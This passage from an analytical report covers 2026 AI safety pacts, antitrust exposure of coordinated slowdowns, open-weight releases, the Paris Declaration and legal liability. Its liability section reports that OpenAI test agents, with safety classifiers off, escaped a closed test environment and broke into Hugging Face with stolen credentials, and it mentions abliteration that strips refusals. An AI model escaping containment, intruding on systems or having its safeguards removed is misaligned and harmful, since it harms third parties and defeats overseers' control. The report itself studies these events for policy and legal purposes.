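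They worried mainly about the cost of complying with government rules, which a large company can afford and a startup may not. Revenue thresholds address that reasonably well. In 2026, critics also object to agreements among the leading companies, which thresholds don't address. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped trying to outdo each other, their customers would lose something even if every small company were exempt.

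The evidence of danger has also changed. In 2023 it was mostly forecasts, and Amodei now thinks slowing down then made little sense. Since the Hugging Face attack, it is much harder to argue that the laboratories invented the danger, though critics can argue as easily as before that they are taking advantage of it.

### When a slowdown breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that some kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means that a judge doesn't ask whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. An agreement between competitors to limit their output is also illegal per se if limiting output is all it does. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits for competition against the harm.

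If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that neither would release a better model before June, a court could well treat the agreement as a limit on output, because the companies compete to sell better models. If they funded safety research together and each chose its own release dates, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good chance of winning. The law firm advises that the form of the agreement matters a lot, however sincere the people behind it are.

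Safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and said that argument belonged in Congress. AI companies would therefore want to show that a slowdown not only prevents disasters but also helps competition, for instance by giving customers more reliable models.

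Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as Musk's xAI is now known) on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegations that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through public statements on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs also treat the employees' July letter as an early stage of the coordination.

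The plaintiffs don't object if a company decides by itself to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation either. These concessions make the case more reasonable than it first sounds, but they weaken the part about the July letter, because its signers did little except ask the government for help.

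Proving an agreement will probably be the hardest part. Companies that behave alike after reading each other's posts haven't necessarily agreed to anything, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a complaint has to contain facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. The words "Dario is right" are weak evidence of one. Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow helps the defendants, since he can hardly have agreed to a slowdown he didn't expect. But his suggestion that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public describes almost exactly the harm the subscribers complain about.

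The court has not reached those questions. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case by invoking arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. By 16 November the judge had denied the company's request to separate itself from the other companies, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision concerns who stays in the case and is no reason to think the plaintiffs will win.

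### What government approval would change

Amodei foresaw the problem and, in his first essay, asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had already been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks without one.

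They may both be right, because they seem to have different conversations in mind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks appear to be about cooperation on safety, not a wider agreement to slow development. The legal risk depends heavily on this difference, as the table shows. The table is a rough guide to American law, and a court could disagree with any row.

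| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| One company delays its own model | Very low, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals lobby together for a law that slows them all | Low, because the law protects joint petitions to government |
| Rivals share details of attacks and software flaws | Low, if they leave out business plans |
| Rivals agree on safety tests, and each decides when to release | Moderate, especially if the tests keep others out |
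| Rivals agree to cap training or delay releases | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Rivals obey a law that caps training | Very low, because the limit comes from the law |

For the third row, companies can rely on a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the FTC and the Justice Department. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical information about threats and doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

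Current and former antitrust officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, said there was no AI exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that the law already permits legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet with any lab that was worried.

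Ferguson makes a good point about combining regulation with an antitrust exemption. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he says the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Regulation can make it harder for new companies to enter a market, and an exemption lets existing companies stop competing with each other. Either is tolerable if customers can still turn to a competitor or a new company, but if the companies get both, customers have nowhere else to go. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

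It is unclear how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei described a narrow waiver, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is narrow. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. This would make the third row of the table safer but would not affect the fifth.

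The kind of approval matters as much as its breadth, and only Congress could reliably protect companies that agreed to cap their training. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say it doesn't intend to sue, but that wouldn't stop four subscribers from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures some protection, including lower damages for those that notify the government, but it was not designed for agreements to do less research.

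Trump's signature on the White House Accord would give the six companies little protection under antitrust law if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price pointed out that federal officials knew about the programme. The Supreme Court said that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had set out how to obtain approval and they hadn't done so.

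A law that imposed the slowdown directly would avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government and not its rivals. Amodei's second essay moves toward this approach. The change improves his legal position and answers the objection to private deals, because legislators would have to defend the limits in public. It does less for Bellamy, who would be as far behind under a badly designed law as under a badly designed agreement.

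### Whether a slowdown would help China

Trump opposes the slowdown for different reasons. He wrote on Truth Social that "the only one that is happy about it is China", and he called the idea that AI will take over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. If the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down, with or without competition from China. The China objection still needs an answer if the danger is real.

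The objection assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down if American developers did, that they would then catch up or take the lead, and that this would be worse than the risks of developing AI quickly. Amodei accepts much of this objection and rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His second essay argues for keeping controls on technology exports to China.

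Chinese state media criticised the plan. China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and said a global framework without China wasn't global. The Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. These reactions are only slight evidence against Trump's claim, because state media could criticise the plan over the export controls while Chinese developers quietly welcomed the extra time.

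China Daily's complaint about who is included is partly fair. Amodei's second step brings together companies from democratic countries before anyone consults Beijing, and he wants to preserve the American lead in the process. A Chinese official could read that as a request to accept second place. This makes the third step harder, since China has little reason to join a slowdown whose organisers say openly that they intend to stay ahead.

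How much a slowdown helps China depends on how long it lasts compared with the American lead. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks sets the United States back by no more than the length of the delay, and by less if other American laboratories carry on. The "extra year or two" in Amodei's first essay could use up the whole lead, unless export controls slow Chinese developers or those developers agree to slow down too. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large and that there are other ways to restrain China. Amodei also says the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, but neither argument would justify a slowdown of unlimited length.

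Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, proposes that the United States and China negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can be sure of controlling them. Her proposal is stricter than Amodei's and closer to the pause he rejects. Including China from the start would remove the worry about it falling behind or racing ahead, provided each side could check on the other.

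Amodei writes that an agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. A limited agreement is more realistic for now. If China cheated on a deal to report dangerous incidents, the United States would lose some information, whereas cheating on a freeze could give China a decisive military advantage. The two governments have begun with a limited agreement, an incident hotline that the White House announced after Xi's visit in September.

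The China objection is also hard to reconcile with the incumbency argument, although some opponents of the slowdown use both. If Chinese developers would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic during a slowdown, then it wouldn't protect the leaders' position, and they would be foolish to propose it for commercial reasons. Critics can make both arguments only by assuming that Chinese models pose a serious military threat but little commercial competition. The competition may be weak for American government contracts, but it's much less plausible that it's weak among startups, which can download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines.

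## Open-weight models and commitments that require control

Open-weight developers can keep some of the usual safety commitments after people download their models, but other commitments depend on the developer still running the model.

| Commitment | What an open-weight developer can do before release | What it can do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Everything a closed laboratory can | Test again, without changing the copies people already have |
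| Disclose abilities and risks | Everything | Everything |
| Monitor use | Watch its own staff and trial users | Watch customers of its own hosted service |
| Withdraw the model | Cancel the release | Take down the official download |
| Shut the model down | Stop every copy | Stop the copies on its own machines |
| Maintain safeguards | Build them in and test them | Publish a better version, which nobody has to install |

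Releasing a model's weights affects testing less than it affects other commitments, but an open-weight developer has more to test. A closed laboratory can test the model its customers will get, with filters and account bans in place. An open-weight developer also needs to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure this by training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), even this version did worse than o3, a closed model below the company's "High" risk level.

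Disclosure may even work better with open weights, since anyone can rerun the developer's tests on the same model and check the published results.

Open-weight developers can monitor only some uses of their models. Mistral and others also sell access to models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse, but a person planning a cyberattack has good reason to use a private copy instead.

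Commitments to maintain safeguards are the hardest for open-weight developers to keep. If a closed laboratory learns of a way around its safeguards, it can fix the problem for all its customers. An open-weight developer can publish a fixed version, but attackers can keep using the old one. Users can also retrain or edit a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, though some safeguards are harder to remove than others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) left material about biological threats out of a model's training data. The resulting model was much harder to retrain for dangerous use than one that had only learned to refuse, but it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

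### Whether a pact rules out open weights

Some people conclude from all this that pacts and open weights conflict. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety pact requires its signatories to keep control of their models.
2. Releasing a model's weights ends the developer's control.
3. So a signatory cannot release the weights of a capable model.

The first premise is false for most pacts so far. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which leaves out weights a company has chosen to publish. The Seoul promise about risk thresholds doesn't require control after release either, if the risks would stay low without it.

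The White House Accord is less carefully worded. Its clause against models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways has no exception for copies on other people's machines. Read literally, the clause would make Nvidia, a signatory, responsible for what a stranger's copy of its Nemotron model does. Nvidia presumably doesn't read it that way, and could argue that an attack the stranger wanted was not "unintended". An auditor would still have to decide which models the clause covers.

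The second premise is true of downloaded copies, but developers can choose when to give up control. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between. A developer could offer a model through its own servers for six months and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. That would give it evidence from real users, though publishing the weights would still be irreversible.

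Other companies also keep some control after a model is released. The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, which many users rent from cloud providers, and a provider can cut off a customer who attacks someone. Cutting off access wouldn't stop a government or a criminal group with its own hardware.

The conclusion is therefore too broad. A pact like Seoul implies that a signatory can't release a model that would exceed its risk threshold once someone removed the safeguards. Meta included a rule like this in its first safety framework, in February 2025. If a model would substantially help someone carry out one of the catastrophes in the framework, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk.

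Capability thresholds make pacts and open weights compatible for now, but a model's abilities can grow after release as people connect it to better tools or find better ways to prompt it. An open-weight developer can't respond by adding restrictions, as a closed laboratory can, so it needs to leave a safety margin below the threshold, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

The rule will also apply more often as models improve. If thresholds stay the same and open-weight developers keep up with the frontier, they will eventually build models they can't release without breaking their commitments. The conflict argument is a weak objection to most open models of the past few years, but it is much more plausible as a prediction about future ones.

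### What open-weight advocates want to protect

Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit. Its signers included Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. They accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They wanted governments to support openness because it enables independent research, exposes AI to public scrutiny and helps new companies enter the market. They called it naive, or worse, to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm.

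Hugging Face, Mistral, Meta and Nvidia made similar arguments in 2026 when they signed Microsoft's open-weights letter. Hugging Face has the most persuasive example, since closed models refused to help it that July. Meta has become more selective about what it releases. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which is compatible with the letter but well short of a promise to publish everything.

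The argument that public scrutiny makes open models safer comes from open-source software, where anyone can report a flaw, maintainers fix it and users install the fix. With model weights, installing the fix helps only users who want the safer version. Scrutiny still improves the next model and exposes problems that a developer might prefer to keep quiet, but it doesn't repair the copies that attackers already have.

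Access for researchers is a stronger argument. Studying what happens inside a model, or how training changes its behaviour, requires the weights. A closed laboratory could give outsiders that access, as Amodei proposes for evaluators, but it would decide who got it, whereas a graduate student can study an open-weight model without asking permission.

Open weights also spread power more widely, which matters to people who fear that safety measures will entrench the leading companies. A startup that has downloaded a model doesn't have to worry that the developer will cut off its access. This benefit is limited, because training a large model is still very expensive, and the few companies that can afford it could stop publishing weights at any time.

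The Open Secure AI Alliance also offers practical help to people who run open models. Mistral's Shieldstral classifier, for instance, can give a hospital or a bank a safeguard it controls. But whoever runs the model decides whether to use the classifier, so tools like this protect honest users from accidents and attacks far better than they protect the public from dishonest users.

### Marginal risk

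Advocates also say that critics blame open models for dangers that would exist anyway. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
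2. Estimate how large the risk would be without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that most left out some of them. For example, researchers might show that an open model could answer a dangerous question but not check whether a search engine could too.

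The framework doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too, but they found a considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made cheap and easy to produce. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024, and it would be a mistake to apply it to models that can break into companies. The six steps still work, but someone has to repeat them for each new generation of models.

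The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the concept in July 2024 when it advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models in its tests, and concluded that releasing it might add slightly to what people could do in biology.

A small marginal risk can be misleading if the baseline keeps changing. Suppose attackers with existing tools succeed ten times a year, and a new open model raises this to eleven. The developer can truthfully say that its release added only one successful attack a year. If nine more developers each publish a slightly better model and compare it with the one before, each can say the same, although attackers now succeed twenty times a year. A pact could solve this by making all signatories use the same baseline, such as the tools available on the day the pact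 began, but none of the pacts discussed here does so.

The comparison also depends on how well closed models are protected. If a persistent attacker can get around a closed model's safeguards, an open model of equal ability adds little risk. If those safeguards mostly work, the open model may be the first model of that ability that an attacker can use, and its marginal risk is large. Many disputes about open weights are mainly disagreements about how well these safeguards work, which may differ for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

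### Irreversible release and the gap with closed models

Critics such as Amodei worry most that nobody can undo a release. This is a good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear, because a developer that waits can still publish later. But waiting harms defenders who need the model in the meantime, as Hugging Face did in July.

How long society has to prepare depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models lagged by five to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. Bellamy's estimate of six months covers only his own institute's model, and benchmarks can overstate the abilities of a model trained with them in mind. Three to six months is therefore a rough guide.

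Suppose open models are six months behind closed ones, and in January a closed laboratory builds a model that finds serious software flaws much faster than people can. Until July, the laboratory can offer it to selected defenders, who find and repair as many flaws as they can. After that, an open model with the same ability may be available to everyone. A pact among closed laboratories would have controlled this ability for six months.

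Advocates can fairly reply that a half-year gap is useful, and that open models help the many defenders whom a closed laboratory would never select for access. But a short gap makes it harder to leave open-weight developers out of a pact. If they don't accept similar thresholds, everyone else's precautions mostly just delay the risks.

### What developers promised in Paris

Open-weight developers did take part in the Paris Declaration, and its text shows the compromise they reached with closed laboratories. The French president's office calls it the "Paris Call". It has three main parts:

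- Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- Everyone accepts responsibility according to their role.
- All three groups will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

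In the second part, developers of frontier models make their own promises, and governments recognise the need for clearer law on large-scale damage. The most important clause for open weights is the shutdown clause, in which developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", according to the full text on Government.nl. The clause covers training and internal use, and its examples include restrictions and pauses as well as complete shutdowns.

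Mistral could sign because the pact includes the words "within their control." The company must be able to stop a model on its own servers, but it promises nothing about copies that other people run on their own computers. Without those words, Mistral would have had to give up open releases, refuse to sign or make a promise it could not keep.

The clause is still useful despite this limit, since it covers cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test at OpenAI. It is weaker in another way because developers promise to build the mechanism but don't say when they will use it, so a company could install an effective off switch and still leave a dangerous model running.

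In a separate clause, developers "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration", which edits a model so that it stops refusing requests. They also acknowledge that it is important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety.

Both camps got something from this clause. Critics of open weights got a public admission from open-weight developers that the risk is real. Advocates got the signature of Anthropic, whose chief executive has warned about open weights, on a text that calls open-weight development beneficial. But the clause doesn't commit developers to reducing the risk, so one could publish a model whose safeguards can be removed in minutes without breaking it.

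The signatories could have promised more without giving up open weights. Developers could test every open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did, and publish the results. Sites that host models could refuse versions that people have altered for dangerous uses. Hugging Face is better placed to do this than any laboratory. The principle that responsibility depends on a company's role could support such refusals, though the Declaration has no specific duties for hosts.

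Another sentence might still bring the pacts into conflict with open weights. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise "across the model lifecycle", which arguably continues after release. How much this demands depends on the standards that governments choose. If a government adopted a standard that required developers to monitor all use of a model, no open-weight developer could comply, and this commitment is not limited to what is "within their control".

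### Who signed

The Canadian Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day of the signing, helps establish who signed. The table compares its list of signatories with the one on the Dutch government's page of 10 November.

| | On both lists | Only on Canada's list | Only on the Dutch list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
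| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | Sakana AI | None |
| Civil society | None | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI | None |

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom might have joined overnight, but new signatures can't explain why the later Dutch list omits Sakana AI. The company may have withdrawn, or the Dutch may have left it out by mistake.

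More likely, the Dutch page mixed up signing and attending. ABC Color, citing a statement from the French presidency, names eight countries whose leaders joined the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at the meeting. Those eight and France are the nine governments on the Dutch list. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, still counted six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November. Global News names Japan among the endorsers, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports only that the British and Japanese prime ministers took part. Finland's president, by contrast, confirmed his country's support for the text. The Japanese prime minister stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

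The best count is therefore six governments and ten companies, plus the four civil-society groups. Nine of the companies and all six governments are certain, because both official lists include them. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom should count as participants until one of them confirms that it signed.

Open-weight developers are well represented on the list. Mistral publishes language models, and the German company Black Forest Labs publishes image generators. Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI have also released the weights of some models. But it's doubtful whether every company on the list is a "developer of frontier models". Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face is known mainly for hosting other people's models. If they don't count as frontier developers, the shutdown clause doesn't apply to them.

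Google and Meta are missing, and their reasons are unclear. The promise to comply strictly with national standards is a more likely reason than the treatment of open weights, given Meta's objections to the EU's Code, though there's no direct evidence for this. The treatment of open weights probably wasn't the obstacle, since the text protects open-weight releases, which Meta has long defended and Google makes with its smaller Gemma models.

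For open weights, the absence of Chinese developers may matter more. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the most widely used open models, and nobody in Paris could accept limits on their behalf. Even if Mistral had made a strict promise about removable safeguards, users could still have downloaded Z.ai's GLM. BetaKit doubted that the declaration could do much without broader support, especially from the United States and China.

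### Why critics say the Declaration lacks teeth

The day after the signing, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, had criticised the declaration for lacking means of enforcement. Stanciuc also reported that the companies had not agreed on any shared risk limits.

CeSIA instead wants "red lines" that would bind every AI developer, and its co-founder Charbel-Raphaël Segerie helped launch a campaign for them in September 2025. Génération-NT's *IA hors de contrôle* quotes him as saying that countries which can't agree on what to do with AI must at least agree on what it must never do. The campaign's examples include AI that copies itself without human control. The organisers wanted an international political agreement by the end of 2026, but the Paris text, signed seven weeks before that deadline, contains no red lines.

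CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* also calls for an international inspection agency, modelled on the one for nuclear sites, because CeSIA expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. The host's version of the declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch copy include the word "verification" among the urgent priorities, but Canada's copy omits it. The difference has little practical effect because no version creates a body that could verify anything.

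Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up, because voluntary standards hadn't worked before. Canada's government may also find it awkward to follow up with Cohere, since it had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company.

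In the declaration's defence, its signatories promise more than good intentions. They agreed to publish evaluation results in a format that lets people compare models, and outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists. If it does, open-weight models will be the easiest to check, because anyone can repeat the tests. The promise of independent evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that doesn't let outsiders test its models could argue that refusing is its existing practice.

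That wording matters most for open weights. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* objects that European law requires a third party to certify a pressure cooker or a bag of cement, while AI developers assess themselves against their own limits on "acceptable risk". A closed laboratory that sets its limit too high may notice and correct the error after release. An open-weight developer can't revisit the decision to release, so it matters a great deal who tests the model beforehand and what result would stop the release. The Declaration lets the developer decide both.

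## Liability: who answers for harm, and what a pledge changes

No safety pact gives an injured person a right to sue, so someone harmed by a badly tested model has to rely on ordinary law. A pledge can still affect the case, because lawyers can use it as evidence of what a company knew, what it told the public and how careful it was.

### Four legal terms

- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone, as when a laboratory tests a hacking agent on a network that it hasn't properly cut off from the internet.
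- Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, so a laboratory under this rule would owe compensation for an agent's escape however good its precautions were.
- Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller answer for injuries from a defective product, such as an AI system that tells a nurse to give ten times the right dose.
- A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions, for instance by blocking negligence suits against a developer whose model has a certificate from an approved auditor.

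Negligence is the usual rule. In California it covers any injury that people cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. American judges sometimes decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, an approach from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose testing an AI agent has a 2% chance of causing a $200 million break-in. The expected harm is $4 million, so a company that refused to spend $1 million on a properly isolated network would be negligent. If the network cost $10 million, it probably wouldn't be. Nobody has good figures like these for AI agents, so lawyers will argue mostly about what the company knew.

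It is less clear how product liability applies, because American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a teenager's death to go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, similarly claims that OpenAI's systems are defectively designed. The EU has settled the question by law, with a new Product Liability Directive that covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

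### How a pledge gets into court

A pledge can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. If all six signatories of the White House Accord hire outside auditors and a seventh developer doesn't, the seventh will have trouble justifying its decision. But following industry practice isn't always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because an industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI companies can expect similar treatment. A signatory that did everything in the Accord could say so in its defence, but a court might decide that the Accord required too little.

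A company that breaks its own pledge gives anyone who sues it better evidence, because it publicly endorsed a precaution and then skipped it. The broken pledge doesn't prove negligence, since a company can promise more than reasonable care requires. That limit is sensible, because companies would promise very little if every broken promise counted as negligence.

A pledge can also expose a company to liability if it deceives consumers. The Federal Trade Commission Act and similar state laws forbid companies to mislead consumers, and can cover statements that don't look like advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so a member of the public could sue over false statements in it. The case settled before trial. A court could treat an AI company's safety pledge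 the same way, because it also reassures customers.

But a broken promise isn't always a deceptive one. The plaintiff generally has to show that the company never meant to keep it, or went on repeating it after it had stopped being true. The claim must also be specific enough for people to rely on. "Robust internal controls" is probably too vague, whereas a company that announces in January that it has hired an auditor is making a claim that is either true or false. The December milestones therefore expose the Accord's signatories to more legal risk than the original text did. This risk also probably explains the phrase "we believe each company should", which the former CFIUS negotiator complained about, since a cautious company lawyer would want that wording.

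Legislators can also make a pledge a condition for legal protection. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has let businesses defend themselves against some data-breach lawsuits by showing that they followed a recognised cybersecurity standard, though no law requires them to adopt one. The EU's Code offers signatories an easier way to prove compliance, which is a much weaker reward because it doesn't protect them from victims' claims.

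### When a company's own agents break in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the obvious test case for liability. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking abilities and had switched off the classifiers that normally stop dangerous cyber activity. Agents running on the models escaped the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into its servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

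Hugging Face, the direct victim, would have a plausible negligence claim. It could argue that nobody should switch off safeguards on a hacking agent without a very secure environment to test it in. But fear of liability deters developers only if someone is likely to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has ruled out a lawsuit. He said the 200-person startup has neither the money nor the time, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *OpenAI enfrenta processo nos EUA por suposta violação de lei sobre ciberataques* (2026).

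The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, the day the Accord's signatories accepted responsibility for developing their technology safely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. LASST isn't asking for damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

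LASST's two main difficulties are that the agents didn't attack it and that a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that warning people about dangerous technology is LASST's usual work.

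The other difficulty is proving knowledge. California's anti-hacking law applies to people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. LASST argues that the agents themselves acted "knowingly", and that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A recent state law, AB 316, stops a company from defending itself by saying that its AI acted on its own. That helps LASST, but it doesn't prove that anyone knew about the break-in. If OpenAI's staff failed to notice what was happening, they were careless, which isn't enough under the anti-hacking law. LASST's separate claim that OpenAI's practices are unfair may be easier to win because it doesn't depend on that law.

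California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which means conduct that harms or endangers a community. He doesn't have to show that the state lost anything. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. That is a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it may hurt OpenAI's defence, because it's harder to call a problem unforeseeable if every laboratory has it.

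Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured people that its experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI made these statements on its own, not as part of a pact, but a court could apply the same reasoning to similar assurances in a pact.

The deception claim may also be worth more money. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both OpenAI defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But when California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted misleading communications one by one and ordered the company to pay about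 $300 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled yet on the claims against OpenAI.

Federal officials could also bring a deception case. According to Reuters, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, though an investigation is not an accusation. If the FTC found that a company had misled people about safety, it usually couldn't fine the company for a first offence, but it could impose an order and seek heavy fines if the company broke it. The company would then be legally required to do something it had previously only promised to do.

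### Whether warnings and pledges count against the companies that make them

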